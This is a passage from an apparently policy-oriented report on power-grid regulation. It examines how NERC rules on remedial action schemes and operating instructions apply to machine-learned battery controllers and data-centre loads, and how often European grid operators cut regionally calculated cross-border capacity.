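An owner must also help to analyse every operation of its scheme, and every failure to operate when expected, within 120 days. The analysis covers whether the right conditions triggered the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it caused harm. The owner must send the results to the coordinator only if they reveal a deficiency. This spares the coordinator routine reports, but leaves the owner to judge whether its own scheme worked properly.

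If there was a deficiency, the owner again has six months to submit a plan, in which the owner sets the timetable for repairs. Any change to the scheme's logic needs a new approval. If everyone takes all the time allowed, the plan arrives about ten months after the incident and the approval comes at about fourteen months, not counting the engineering work or any dispute over the coordinator's comments. In the meantime, the coordinator or the transmission operator can restrict how the grid runs, which gives the owner a reason to hurry.

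Finally, the owner must test the whole scheme at least every six years, or every twelve for a scheme with limited impact. It can test one segment at a time, and if parts of the scheme operate correctly during a real event, that counts as a test of those parts. Coyne gives January 1, 2027, as the deadline for the first round of tests on the six-year cycle.

### The lighter tier

A scheme has "limited impact" if it cannot cause or contribute to cascading failure, the uncontrolled break-up of the grid, generators falling out of step, voltage instability or collapse, or oscillations that die away too slowly. This must be true both when the scheme operates when it shouldn't and when it fails to operate when it should. The scheme that protects the two 500 MW lines might qualify if its owner could show that losing 300 MW by mistake is harmless, and that an overload on the surviving line would not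 spread beyond a small area.

The owner may propose limited-impact status, but the coordinator decides. A limited-impact scheme does not have to pass the tests for the failure of a single component, which can save the cost of duplicate equipment. It also gets the longer interval between functional tests. The scheme still needs approval, and the planner rechecks its status every five years. FERC made clear in Order 837 that the status does not relax NERC's separate planning standard.

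Several companies wanted to know in advance which schemes would qualify. Arizona Public Service asked for criteria set region by region, but NERC's drafters preferred to leave each case to the coordinator. The company also wanted to delete the word "contribute" as too vague, but NERC kept it because most grid failures have more than one cause. Bonneville, a federal power agency in the Northwest, proposed to FERC a definition based on a local area whose boundary the scheme's owner would set, which would have let owners influence how strictly others examined their schemes. FERC refused to require any formal definition, citing the variety of schemes.

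The West's older local category was more concrete. It covered schemes whose failure would cause the loss of less than 300 MW of load and less than 1,000 MW of generation, and would not breach the region's planning criteria. Existing schemes in that category kept their lighter status when the new standard took effect. The example battery's 200 MW output is well below the generation limit, but a new scheme cannot qualify by size alone, because a 200 MW error may be trivial in a strong part of the grid but cause a voltage collapse at the end of a long, heavily loaded line.

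### Australia's guidelines

Australia relies more on consultation. The *Draft Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* (2022) from AEMO, which operates the country's main electricity market, describe how the network company usually designs a scheme in consultation with AEMO. The draft guidelines are "not binding", and the National Electricity Rules prevail wherever the two conflict, so any power AEMO has to refuse a scheme must come from the rules. AEMO has since concluded its consultation on the guidelines, according to its *Publication of Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* (2022).

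A company that ignored the guidelines might still have trouble defending its design after an accident, because AEMO offers them as a reference for good industry practice as the rules define it. The guidelines also grade schemes by the consequences of failing to operate, operating by mistake or interfering with another scheme, which allows finer distinctions than North America's two tiers.

The Australian definition is also broader. It covers schemes that usually act after a failure on the grid, when they detect conditions that could push the network out of a satisfactory state. It does not require those conditions to be determined beforehand. AEMO explicitly includes emergency schemes that raise the output of batteries, and excludes controls whose main purpose is to keep voltage and frequency satisfactory in normal conditions. A learned controller that stabilized the grid after a line failure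 would fit this definition more easily than NERC's.

### Does a learned controller count?

NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme covers only responses to "predetermined" conditions, whereas the previous one covered "abnormal or predetermined" conditions. NERC's *"Remedial Action Scheme" Definition Development* (2014) explains that the old wording was so broad that it might have included ordinary voltage regulators and capacitor switches. The new definition also lists fourteen exclusions.

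Most of the example controller's daily work probably falls outside the new definition of a remedial action scheme. One exclusion covers a controller that regulates voltage equipment using measurements from the same station. Another covers remote switching of capacitors and reactors for voltage regulation that an operator would otherwise do by hand. A third covers generator controls and may or may not extend to a battery. The example controller does not fit neatly into any of these exclusions because it coordinates several substations. But Henneberg and Erwin point out that a system outside the exclusions is a remedial action scheme only if it also meets the definition itself. The definition requires a response to a predetermined emergency, and choosing efficient voltages and battery output throughout the day is not such a response.

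Suppose the utility adds a rule that cuts the battery's output to zero if a particular line opens. That rule is a remedial action scheme even if it runs on the same computer as the rest of the control system, because NERC's classification doesn't depend on the hardware or software platform. NERC would classify only the emergency function, so the coordinator could review that rule without reviewing the rest.

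This separation fails if one neural network does both jobs. A network trained on thousands of simulated line failures may learn to cut the battery's output after some of them, without anyone having written down the conditions that trigger the cut. On a narrow reading, the controller does not detect "predetermined" conditions and needs no approval, even though it does the same work as a scheme that would. On a broader reading, the engineers predetermined the conditions when they chose which failures to simulate. The broader reading suits the standard's purpose better, but the narrow one is closer to its wording, so a utility that wanted to avoid a review could reasonably argue that none is required.

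A utility that accepted the review would have trouble completing the submission. Under the checklist, the coordinator verifies that the right events lead to the right actions, but it cannot do this by reading a model's parameters. The utility would have to submit test results instead of readable logic, and the standard does not specify how many tests are enough.

### Does retraining need a new approval?

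Owners must return to the coordinator for approval before making a "functional modification". The term covers changes to the conditions a scheme monitors, the actions it takes, its logic or its level of redundancy, and any hardware change beyond a like-for-like replacement. It does not cover correcting an existing error in the logic, or changing a trigger level if nothing else has to change. In NERC's example, a scheme arms itself when the flow on two lines exceeds 500 MW, and lowering that figure to 450 MW needs no new approval.

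Retraining a model in effect changes the scheme's logic, although a vendor could argue that it is like adjusting a trigger, since only the model's numbers change and its structure stays the same. When the trigger falls from 500 to 450 MW, an engineer knows that the scheme will behave differently only when the flow is between those figures. Retraining sets no such limit on when the behavior will change.

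The exemption for correcting errors is harder to apply to learned models. In fixed logic, an error is a departure from the documented design. A learned model has no such design, so a vendor could describe almost any retraining as correcting errors in the previous version. A coordinator could reject that argument, because NERC's drafters called their list of functional modifications guidance, not a formal definition. But the coordinator has to know about the retraining to object, and the owner first decides whether to submit it. An owner that treats each new version as a correction can therefore bypass the coordinator's veto.

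If every retraining does need approval, and each review takes four months and starts when the previous one ends, the coordinator can approve three versions a year. The vendor of the example controller delivers four. The first version would wait four months and each later one a month longer than the one before, so that

waiting time for version k = k + 3 months

By the end of the second year, a new version would wait eleven months.

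The utility could skip versions, the coordinator could review two at once, or they could agree on a faster schedule. Bonneville told FERC that western reviews took two weeks and that a four-month limit would delay its projects. FERC kept the limit to make the rule uniform, but noted that it was only a default. Three reviews a year is therefore the default pace, not a legal maximum, and a coordinator that took two weeks for each review could complete 26 a year. Some coordinators might still find three a year convenient, and Henneberg and Erwin suggest review meetings three times a year as one possible arrangement.

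Slow reviews also reduce safety, because the old model keeps running while an improved one waits for approval. The vendor may respond by saving up its changes for one large update, which is harder to examine than several small ones. The later checks also don't suit a model that is retrained often. The vendor would deliver 24 versions in the six years between required functional tests, and a test of one version would be weak evidence about the next.

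### Approving each model or approving its limits

The alternative is to approve an operating envelope, a set of fixed limits that any version of the model must stay within. For the example controller, these are the 5% voltage band, the battery's safe range of charge and the cap of 20 MW a minute. The coordinator would ask whether the grid could tolerate the worst thing a model might do within those limits. If so, the vendor could retrain the model as often as it liked without a new review.

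Let π(s) be the command that the model chooses in grid state s, and E(s) the set of commands that the limits allow in that state. The two approvals rest on different claims:

approving a model: π(s) is acceptable in every state s that was tested

approving an envelope: every command in E(s) is acceptable in every state s that was studied

The claim about the envelope is much stronger, and it remains true after retraining. It resembles the case for limited-impact status, where the owner shows that even a mistake could not start a wider failure. But a coordinator who assumes the worst possible model will set tight limits, which may leave a good model little room to be useful.

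Approving a model leaves the untested states unchecked. Suppose that it passes n tests, drawn at random from real operating conditions, without a bad command. At 95% confidence, the highest rate of bad commands p that is consistent with this record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a bad command, the true rate of bad commands could still be 3 in 10,000. For a controller that issues a command every five seconds, or 17,280 a day, that would mean about five bad commands a day. To rule out an average of more than one a year, the utility would need about 19 million tests without a bad command. The utility could run that many in a simulator, but the reliability of the result would depend on how accurately the simulator represents the real system.

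| What goes wrong | Approving each model | Approving an envelope |
|---|---|---|
| A command outside the limits | Reviewers catch it only if a test provokes it | Fixed logic blocks it |
| A bad command inside the limits | Reviewers may catch it in similar tests | Nothing stops it, but the study should show that the grid can tolerate it |
| No action when the grid needs it | Reviewers may catch it in tests of emergencies | Nothing stops it |
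| Several controllers moving together | Reviewers miss it unless they test them together | The study misses it unless it covers them together |
| A change in the grid after approval | The next version's review may catch it | The next study may catch it, perhaps years later |

An envelope can also omit a limit that matters. The example controller's fixed logic restricts how far voltage may move but not how often. A faulty model could alternate every few seconds between the lowest and highest permitted voltages. Every request would be within the 5% band, but the repeated changes would wear out the equipment and make customers' lights flicker. The battery's cap gives better protection because it limits how fast its output can change. If the output reversed direction every two seconds, it could move by less than 1 MW each way.

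The cap gives less protection when several batteries act together. Ten batteries running the same vendor's model could change their combined output by 200 MW a minute, or 1,000 MW in five minutes, while each stayed within its own approved limits. The coordinator is best placed to notice this, but only if it studies the batteries as a group.

Failure to act is the most serious gap, because a model that does nothing never breaks a limit. Inaction mostly costs the utility money unless the coordinator counts on the battery in an emergency, in which case the envelope is not enough. The utility could then put the emergency response into fixed logic and submit that as a remedial action scheme, while the learned model handles routine operation within the envelope. The coordinator would review the fixed logic and the envelope, and retraining the model would change neither.

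This arrangement needs a stricter rule on modifications than the current standard provides. The original study assumed a cap of 20 MW a minute, but an owner might claim that raising it to 40 is no more significant than a new trigger level because only one number changes. The approval would have to state that any change to a limit requires a new review, and the vendor's quarterly package must not be able to change the limits when it updates the model.

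## Who gives orders in real time, and when may an order be refused?

NERC rules set out who can give an operating instruction in real time, who must obey it and the few grounds for refusing. They are separate from the rules for reviewing remedial action schemes. A reliability coordinator has four months for such a review, but may have only minutes to respond when something goes wrong on the running grid.

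### The chain of command

The reliability coordinator is at the top of the real-time chain of command. NERC's standard IRO-001-4, *Reliability Coordination*, requires it to protect the reliability of its area by acting directly or by issuing operating instructions. FERC approved the revised standard, along with several related ones, in *Order No. 817* (2015).

NERC divides the system operator's work into two roles, though one company may hold both. A balancing authority matches supply with demand, and a transmission operator keeps the high-voltage network within its limits. NERC's standard TOP-001-6, *Transmission Operations*, also gives each of them the authority to issue orders.

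| Who gives the instruction | Who must obey |
|---|---|
| Reliability coordinator | Transmission operators, balancing authorities, generator operators, distribution providers |
| Transmission operator | Balancing authorities, generator operators, distribution providers |
| Balancing authority | Transmission operators, generator operators, distribution providers |

The balancing authority and the transmission operator can therefore command each other and give a third party contradictory orders. Suppose the balancing authority tells the utility in the running example to discharge 150 MW from its battery, while the transmission operator tells it to stop discharging because a nearby line is overloaded. Neither standard has an exception for contradictory orders. The utility's best course is to call the reliability coordinator, whose instruction binds all three (other rules apply when two coordinators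 disagree).

Transmission operators in the same coordinator's area must also help one another on request if they can. The operator asking must first use its own comparable emergency procedures, so it cannot ask a neighbour to cut off customers before cutting off its own.

NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel to change or preserve the state, status, output or input of part of the bulk grid. The definition excludes discussion of possible options. The coordinator doesn't have to declare an emergency before issuing an operating instruction. In the notes to IRO-001-4, NERC quotes FERC's view that directives "should be mandatory at all times, and not just during emergencies", and says it changed the standard's wording in response.

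### The permitted grounds

Both standards let a recipient refuse an instruction only if carrying it out is physically impossible or would violate a safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirement. A generator operator cannot refuse on the grounds that the instruction would lose it money or breach a sales contract, or that its engineers think the coordinator has misread the situation.

The list of grounds for refusal is closed for practical reasons. The company that obeys an order bears the cost, while most of the benefit may go to its neighbours, so it would be tempted to use a general right to refuse unreasonable orders. It also usually sees less of the grid than the coordinator and cannot check the coordinator's reasoning in time. The coordinator has at most 30 minutes to correct the most dangerous breaches, which is too little time to negotiate over each instruction.

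A recipient that cannot comply with an instruction must tell whoever gave it. IRO-001-4 sets no deadline in minutes, but its table of violations refers to failing to inform the coordinator "upon recognition" of the inability.

During an event, the recipient of an order alone decides whether to refuse it, though NERC or one of its regional bodies (in Québec, the province's energy regulator) may examine the decision later. If the company relied on a safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirement, it must produce a copy of that requirement. An experienced operator's sense that something is wrong is therefore a weak defence unless a written rule supports it. Companies must normally keep voice recordings for 90 days and documents for 12 months. Under IRO-001-4, disobeying without a valid ground is always a "severe" violation, as is failing to report an inability to comply.

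Neither standard requires companies to report each refusal to NERC, so they produce no regular count like those available for some refusals in Europe.

The utility can veto an order to discharge its battery, but not an order to stop charging it. If the utility will not stop charging, the coordinator can tell the transmission operator to open the breaker that connects the battery. If the utility will not discharge the battery, nobody else can make it do so, and the coordinator has to keep the grid within its limits by finding the 150 MW elsewhere or having customers disconnected.

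### When a controller receives the order

NERC's standards impose duties on companies, not on their software. If the example controller fails to carry out an instruction, the utility has failed to comply as the battery's operator, even if nobody on its staff chose that outcome. The vendor is not among the parties that must obey. The utility may be able to recover its losses from the vendor under their contract, but it still has to answer to NERC.

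A controller can recognise some grounds for refusal much more easily than others.

| Ground | Example at the battery | Can the controller recognise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical impossibility | The battery is empty | Yes, from its charge readings |
| Equipment requirement | The cells are above the manufacturer's temperature limit | Yes, if the sensors work |
| Safety requirement | A technician is working inside the battery building | Only if someone has entered this in the system or a sensor detects it |
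| Regulatory or statutory requirement | A permit restricts noise from the cooling fans at night | Only if engineers have programmed the restriction |

Engineers can put the measurable grounds for refusal into fixed logic and link each one to the document the utility would later have to show. A learned model that refuses an order because the situation resembles earlier equipment failures may well be right, but no such document supports its refusal.

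Valid grounds for refusal are probably rare, so even a model that makes few errors could be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 instructions give valid grounds for refusal, and the model recognises 19 of them but also wrongly finds grounds in 3% of the other 980, or about 29. It would then refuse 48 instructions, and about 60% of those refusals would be unjustified. The utility could have a person check every refusal, which would take a few minutes each time and prevent most of the 29 mistakes. This check would not catch the one valid ground the model missed, because the controller would obey that instruction. If the missed ground was a technician inside the building, a physical lock on the equipment would have to protect them.

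The controller's fixed limits can also cause a refusal. If the coordinator wants the battery to go from zero to 150 MW in three minutes, the cap of 20 MW a minute allows only 60 MW by then, and reaching 150 MW takes seven and a half minutes. Because the inverters could physically go faster, the utility would have to show that the cap is an equipment or regulatory requirement. It might succeed if the cap comes from the manufacturer or from a binding condition of the coordinator's approval. If the cap comes only from the insurance policy, the utility has a weaker case, because contractual obligations are not among the listed grounds for refusal. It could then have to breach either the standard or its policy.

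### When the controller has already acted

The controller changes the battery's output every few seconds, while a spoken instruction takes perhaps a minute to give and confirm. By the time an instruction arrives, the controller may already have made it impossible to carry out. Suppose the battery has 400 MWh available at 5 p.m. and the learned model, responding to high prices, discharges it at 200 MW for two hours. At 7 p.m. the coordinator asks for 150 MW. The utility may refuse because the battery is empty, and under both standards it may do so even though its own controller emptied the battery.

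The coordinator could have prevented this by ordering the utility at 5 p.m. to hold energy in reserve, since an operating instruction can require a utility to maintain a state as well as change one. But the coordinator would have needed to know how much energy was left and what the controller was likely to do next. Its power to command therefore depends on data that it may have to get from the utility or the vendor.

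The coordinator may also order the utility to keep the battery's output where it already is, for example at 150 MW. Confirming the present reading isn't enough, because the controller may choose a different output a few seconds later. Someone has to lock the setting until the coordinator releases it. Even then, the fixed rule in the inverters could change the output within milliseconds if the frequency dropped. The coordinator would probably welcome that response, so the two organisations should agree beforehand that an order to hold the output leaves the frequency rule switched on.

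NERC's definition refers to a command by operating personnel, so a recipient could argue that it had no duty to obey instructions that the coordinator's software sent without a person involved. Generators already follow automatic signals from grid computers under market rules and contracts. But a learned system that replaced the coordinator's staff in an emergency would need a clearer basis for its authority.

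TOP-001-6 also requires each transmission operator and balancing authority to authorise its control-room operators to approve planned outages of its control equipment. If the utility in the example holds one of these roles and the vendor's quarterly update takes some of that equipment out of service, the operator on shift can postpone the work during a heatwave, even if managers approved the new version weeks earlier.

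### The distribution utility's override

Small resources, such as home batteries and solar panels, get their orders through aggregators, companies that group them and offer them as a single supplier. FERC's Order 2222, issued in September 2020, requires the regional power markets to admit aggregators. The market operator dispatches the group, and the aggregator divides the work among its members. The power flows through the wires of a local distribution utility, which may be neither the buyer nor the seller.

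The order requires the market's rules to let the distribution utility override the dispatch when needed to keep its network reliable or safe. Suppose an aggregator has 2,000 home batteries of 5 kW each and the market operator calls for all 10 MW. If 400 are connected through an overheating transformer, the utility can block those 400, which reduces the response by 2 MW.

A distribution utility's override differs from a refusal under NERC's standards because the utility did not receive the order. It is also more flexible because a local engineer may judge that a transformer is in danger without citing a requirement that the dispatch would violate. FERC limited the scope for abuse by requiring the coordination process to be transparent and non-discriminatory, which matters because the utility may own batteries that compete with the ones it blocks.

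The aggregator carries much of the financial risk. Under Order 2222, a market's existing penalties for failing to perform still apply when a utility's override causes the failure. In the example, the aggregator has to find 2 MW elsewhere or pay any penalty the market imposes. This discourages it from signing up too many customers behind one weak transformer, but it also makes the aggregator pay for a decision it cannot control.

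The distribution utility can use the override to stop a market dispatch and protect its own wires, but as a distribution provider it must still obey the reliability coordinator's operating instructions. If the coordinator then instructs it to let the batteries run, the utility can refuse only on one of the grounds NERC permits.

A utility could let its own learned controller use the override automatically, blocking and releasing batteries as local voltage changed. The utility would then have to be able to show that the controller treated all aggregators alike, which would be hard without a record of why each battery was blocked.

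### Data centres outside the chain

A large customer can affect the grid as much as a power plant without being in the chain of command. On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disappeared from one part of the eastern US grid without an order from any utility or coordinator. NERC's *Incident Review* traces most of the loss to two sets of automatic controls that reacted to each other.

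At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrestor failed on a 230,000-volt line and caused a short circuit. The line's protection disconnected it within a fraction of a second, as designed. Because many faults are temporary, the equipment at each end then tried three times to reconnect the line. This fault was permanent, so the attempts caused more short circuits, six in all within 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to 25% to 40% of normal.

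Data centres use batteries or flywheels to keep their computers running through such dips. Some also have a control that counts the dips and typically moves the whole site to backup power if it detects three within a minute. The site then stays off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

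With so much less demand, the grid's frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Local voltage reached 7% above nominal, and operators switched off capacitor banks to bring it down. The event caused no serious harm, but the operators had not anticipated it. The reconnection equipment belonged to the grid, and the counters belonged to its customers.

The losses have since grown. On July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230,000-volt line out of service in Northern Virginia, according to PJM, the system operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region and part of the Midwest. Data centres moved 2,970 MW to backup power. This raised the grid's voltage, which led others to move a further 1,099 MW. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, the largest drop of its kind in PJM's history. Its operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits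 in nine minutes.

### What NERC has asked for

In May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious type, on computational loads such as data centres and cryptocurrency mines. The alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies, including modelling these sites better, installing recorders to capture what they do in a disturbance, and testing them before they connect. The seventh is to set up communications with the sites and issue instructions to prevent emergencies.

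The alert did not give anyone the power to issue orders. Grid companies had to acknowledge it and report on their progress, but NERC could not penalise them for ignoring its advice. Data centres had even less of a duty, because NERC had not registered them and its standards did not apply to them. A draft in NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) papers stated that sites should follow instructions "within the limits of their equipment". In the published version, the expectation that they comply was moved to a footnote and is still only a recommendation.

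NERC is now trying to bring the largest sites into its system. In August, it proposed two new categories of registered company, the computational load owner and the computational load operator (NERC, 2026). In *NERC Computational Load Standards*, Brinckman (2026) explained to a meeting of utilities that the thresholds had changed since April.

| | April proposal | August proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum demand | 20 MW | 50 MW |
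| Minimum connection voltage | 60,000 volts | 100,000 volts |
| Type of site | At least 1 MW of computing | Mainly computing equipment |

According to Brinckman, the August thresholds would cover 86% of the 79,502 MW of US data-centre demand expected by the end of 2027, and a 75 MW threshold would cover 80%. The August thresholds would still leave about 11,000 MW outside the rules, nearly three times the amount lost in July 2026. Forty 45 MW sites could together drop 1,800 MW without any of them having to register.

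FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued six days before the July event, gave NERC until December 31 to file the first standards. The standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October with the 50 MW and 100,000-volt thresholds (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Brinckman expected FERC to approve it in the first quarter of 2027.

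### Command or only information?

Registration and the standards that accompany it would give grid operators both information from data centres and the authority to instruct them. The August draft of one standard, CLO-002, would require data centres to supply the information that operators need to monitor the grid and plan for the next day. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation by an ERCOT employee, reports that the draft would also require owners to comply with operating instructions. Wharton (2026) told PJM's members in *Project 2026-02 Outreach* that an earlier draft changed the definition of an operating instruction to include computational load sites. Without that change, an order to a customer might not count as an operating instruction.

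According to Brinckman, CLO-002 borrows its language from standards that include IRO-001 and TOP-001. Data centres would therefore probably get the same short list of grounds for refusal as power plants. If so, a company could not refuse an order to reduce its demand on the grounds that it would lose a week of AI training or break a promise to its own customers.

According to Meier's summary, the site's owner must comply with operating instructions, and the site's operator must maintain communications, train its staff to receive spoken instructions, and follow those instructions. The owner and the operator may be different companies, for example when a property firm leases a building to a cloud provider. Both would then have a duty to act on the same instruction, and their lease would need to specify who can shut down which computers, and how quickly.

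The data-centre industry expected a large change. Uptime Institute's *Draft grid rules position data centers as active grid participants* (2026) described an early version of the rules that would require at least one certified employee on site during a grid event. It also said that data centres are difficult to treat like power plants because a generator's electrical behaviour stays fairly stable, while data centres replace their computers every three to seven years.

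That difficulty affects approval as well as command. Another of the proposed standards would require planners to study a site again after a "qualified change", which each planning coordinator would define for its area. In its alert, NERC suggests including growth in demand, new equipment settings and a switch to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. The Uptime Institute wants planners to consider only changes at the grid connection, because new computers rarely alter a site's electrical characteristics. Under that approach, companies could freely replace hardware and software behind the connection, much as a vendor could retrain a model within an approved envelope.

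Neither registration nor the power to command would have prevented the loss of July 2024. The operators had 16 seconds between the first dip and the third, too little time to understand the problem and tell dozens of sites to stay connected. The power to command would have helped in the following hours, when someone had to decide which sites should reconnect and how fast. NERC's review warns that an uncontrolled return of so much demand could cause further problems.

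Someone would have had to change the counters' settings beforehand to prevent the disconnection itself. The first standards set no minimum for "ride-through", the ability to stay connected through a brief disturbance. Wharton attributes the delay in setting one to the technical work still needed, and PJM expects ride-through requirements in 2027. Until then, planners will be able to demand information about the settings, and grid companies can set their own conditions for new connections, but NERC's standards will not prohibit a data centre from disconnecting after three dips.

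## How often do local operators overrule a regional calculation?

NERC doesn't regularly count refused instructions, but Europe publishes something close to such a count. On Italy's northern borders in 2025, transmission system operators (TSOs) cut the trading capacity calculated for the next day in 80.70% of periods. This figure alone doesn't show whether the operators or the calculation was right, because some of the cuts were probably reporting errors and others reversed an increase that a separate rule had added to the calculation.

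### What the regional centres calculate

A factory in Milan can buy power from a French nuclear plant only if the lines along the way have room for it. Regional coordination centres calculate how much room there is, first a day ahead and again during the day. Two of them, Coreso in Brussels and TSCNET in Munich, share this work in central Europe. Transmission system operators (TSOs) own the centres and fill their management boards, but EU law requires the centres to act independently of the TSOs' interests.

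GridCapa, a software project for capacity calculation, lists the main steps for Core, a region that stretches from France to Romania. Each TSO sends the centre a model of its grid and a list of remedial actions, such as changing a transformer's tap or rerouting power. The centre merges the models, selects the remedial actions that allow the most secure trade, and calculates the limits. The TSOs then validate the result before it goes to the power market.

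Core's method sets a limit for each important line:

Σ (PTDF × NP) ≤ RAM

NP is a zone's net exports, PTDF is the share of those exports that flows over the line, and RAM is the line's remaining margin for cross-border trade. The sum covers all zones. Suppose 30% of one zone's exports flow over a line with a margin of 700 MW, and no other zone's trade affects that line. The zone can export 700 / 0.3, or about 2,333 MW. If a TSO cuts the margin by 150 MW, the zone can export 500 MW less.

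Italy North, the region that covers Italy's northern borders, uses a simpler method that produces a maximum transfer for each border.

In both regions, TSOs must normally offer at least 70% of the secure capacity for cross-border trade. The remaining 30% covers forecasting errors and the flows caused by trade inside each country. If domestic trade takes up 450 MW of a 1,000 MW line, only 550 MW is free, but the TSO must still offer 700 MW. It has to make room through remedial actions, such as paying one power station to produce less and another to produce more (redispatching). The TSO may offer less than 70% if the available remedial actions cannot keep the grid secure.

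During validation, a TSO's staff compare the result with what they know about their own grid, which may include a problem on a smaller line that the regional calculation left out. Core's calculation has used a 220,000-volt threshold for the lines it monitors. In November 2025 its TSOs asked for permission to consider 110,000-volt lines during validation, and the region's regulators agreed, according to *Decision No 10/2026* from ACER, the EU agency that coordinates national energy regulators.

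### From binding decisions to coordinated actions

The European Commission originally wanted regional bodies to have more authority. In November 2016 it proposed "regional operational centres" that could make binding decisions on capacity calculation and security analysis. TSOs could disregard a decision only if it would harm the safety of the system. TSOs and several governments objected that national operators would lose some of their power to prevent blackouts but would still be held responsible for them.

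The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/943* (2019) contains the compromise. It calls the regional bodies coordination centres, replaces binding decisions with "coordinated actions", and leaves the transmission system operators responsible for keeping the system secure.

Under Article 42, a TSO must carry out a coordinated action unless doing so "would result in a violation of the operational security limits" that the TSO has defined. It cannot refuse because of the cost or because it has general doubts about the calculation. North American operators have more grounds for refusal, but a European TSO sets the limits that can justify its own refusal. It must follow the EU's guideline on system operation when setting them, but cautious limits give it more opportunities to refuse.

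A TSO that refuses an action must report its detailed reasons to the centre and the region's other TSOs "without undue delay". The centre then assesses how the refusal affects the others and may propose different actions. Any TSO in the region can also request a review, after which the centre confirms or changes the action. The action stays in force during the review unless it would break a TSO's security limits.

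The centres issue coordinated actions for only two of their sixteen tasks, capacity calculation and security analysis. For the rest, they issue recommendations, which a TSO can depart from for any reason as long as it submits a justification. The countries of a region can jointly decide to let their centre issue coordinated actions for more tasks.

### The count for Italy North

Coreso and TSCNET (2026) published the 2025 figures in their annual monitoring report. The 2024 figures below are calculated from the share of periods without a reduction, which ACER published in *Regional Coordination Centres’ (RCC) reporting obligations in 2024* (2025).

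| Share of periods in which TSOs reduced the capacity | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead | 43.00% | 80.70% |
| Intraday | 39.63% | 55.16% |

In 2025, the market received the initial day-ahead calculation unchanged in 8.60% of cases. In another 10.70%, no transmission system operator (TSO) made a cut, but automatic adjustments such as minimum values had already changed the result.

Any TSO can request a reduction, either on one border or for the whole region, so the regional figure can be high even if each TSO rarely objects. Five TSOs take part, from Italy, France, Switzerland, Austria and Slovenia. If each objected independently with probability p, at least one would object with probability

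1 − (1 − p)⁵

This equals 80.70% when p is about 28%, and 55.16% when p is about 15%. The TSOs do not act independently, since a heatwave or a failed line can affect several of them at once. One TSO may also account for most of the cuts. But the regional figure of 80.70% does not mean that a typical TSO rejected four results out of five.

Coreso and TSCNET also warn that the day-ahead count may be too high. One or more TSOs sent back validation values equal to the capacity they had received, and the reporting system recorded these as reductions. The centres are correcting this for 2026 but have not said how many of the 2025 reductions were false. The 2025 rate would fall to the 2024 rate only if nearly half of the recorded reductions were false, and the 2024 figure may contain the same error.

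Some of the real cuts lowered a substitute minimum rather than the calculated capacity. When the calculated capacity is very low, the process replaces it with a minimum derived from backup figures. TSOs often judged that this minimum did not reflect the actual risks and used validation to lower it. For example, if the calculation gives 5,000 MW, the minimum raises this to 6,000 MW, and a TSO cuts it to 5,300 MW, the statistics record a reduction even though the final figure is higher than the one the centre calculated.

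The grid was also under recurring stress. On some lines, the available remedial actions could not solve the predicted overloads, so the software found no secure result and the centres had to use fallback values. Coreso and TSCNET add that major maintenance near the French-Swiss border and on the Austrian grid may have led to more cuts. They had expected fewer cuts after they began to base the day-ahead calculation on a forecast of each zone's net exports, but the number did not fall.

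### Why nobody used the formal power

None of these cuts was a refusal under Article 42, because the centres issued no coordinated actions in Italy North or Core in 2025. There is therefore no refusal rate for coordinated actions yet, and the 80.70% cannot be used as one.

In Core, the centres and TSOs had not yet introduced coordinated validation, or the procedure for confirming the coordinated actions that depend on it. In Italy North, the existing rules already allow capacity to fall below the legal minimum when remedial actions run out, without a formal order from the centre. Coreso and TSCNET argue that this process therefore achieves the purpose of a coordinated action, but it does not include the refusal and explanation procedure in Article 42.

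The formal power will be introduced slowly. According to the meeting papers of the *Core/CE Consultative Group & IN STK Forum* (2026), Core's TSOs planned to take the first steps towards coordinated validation in 2026 and 2027. They will complete it in a new Central Europe region that merges Core and Italy North, where the joint day-ahead calculation is due to start in January 2028. To make full use of remedial actions, they will also need a joint security analysis. Core was due to have this by mid-2025, but ACER now expects it in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Coreso and TSCNET paused their software programme for the analysis in 2025 after running into problems, and have not confirmed a new date.

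Core's TSOs can still make cuts in the meantime. JAO, the office that auctions cross-border capacity for the TSOs, tracks the share of periods in which each TSO intervened and the average adjustment for each line affected in its *Core FB MC Operational KPI report* (2026).

### How TSOs accept or refuse remedial actions

The centres also look for overloads that could occur the next day and help the TSOs agree on remedies. TSOs send their grid models by 6 p.m., and the centres simulate the failure of individual lines and other equipment. The TSOs discuss the results in a conference call at 9 p.m., which usually ends by 10. A TSO can request another run if an overload remains or a planned remedy is no longer available. The centres repeat the analysis every hour during the following day.

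The TSOs set up this older process voluntarily. In the planned replacement, software will recommend the most effective and economical remedial actions, and every affected TSO will assess an action before agreeing to it. Suppose a line in Austria would be overloaded and the cheapest remedy is to change the setting of a transformer in Slovenia. The Slovenian TSO could refuse if this would overload one of its own lines. The centre would then have to find another remedy, perhaps redispatching power stations at much greater cost.

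Coreso and TSCNET publish no acceptance or refusal rate for remedial actions, because the new process was not running in 2025.

ACER has recorded a few rejected recommendations on another subject. Some countries pay power plants to be available in case of a shortage, and the centres recommend how much foreign capacity can take part. Belgium, France and Poland did not adopt the centres' recommendations for 2023. The Polish TSO explained that the method defined the country's borders differently from Polish law. The Belgian and French TSOs objected to the quality of the European study behind the recommendations and to its scenarios, which did not match their own. These refusals concerned annual planning, but outsiders can examine the reasons for them, which is not possible for the Italy North percentages.

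### Local knowledge or local caution?

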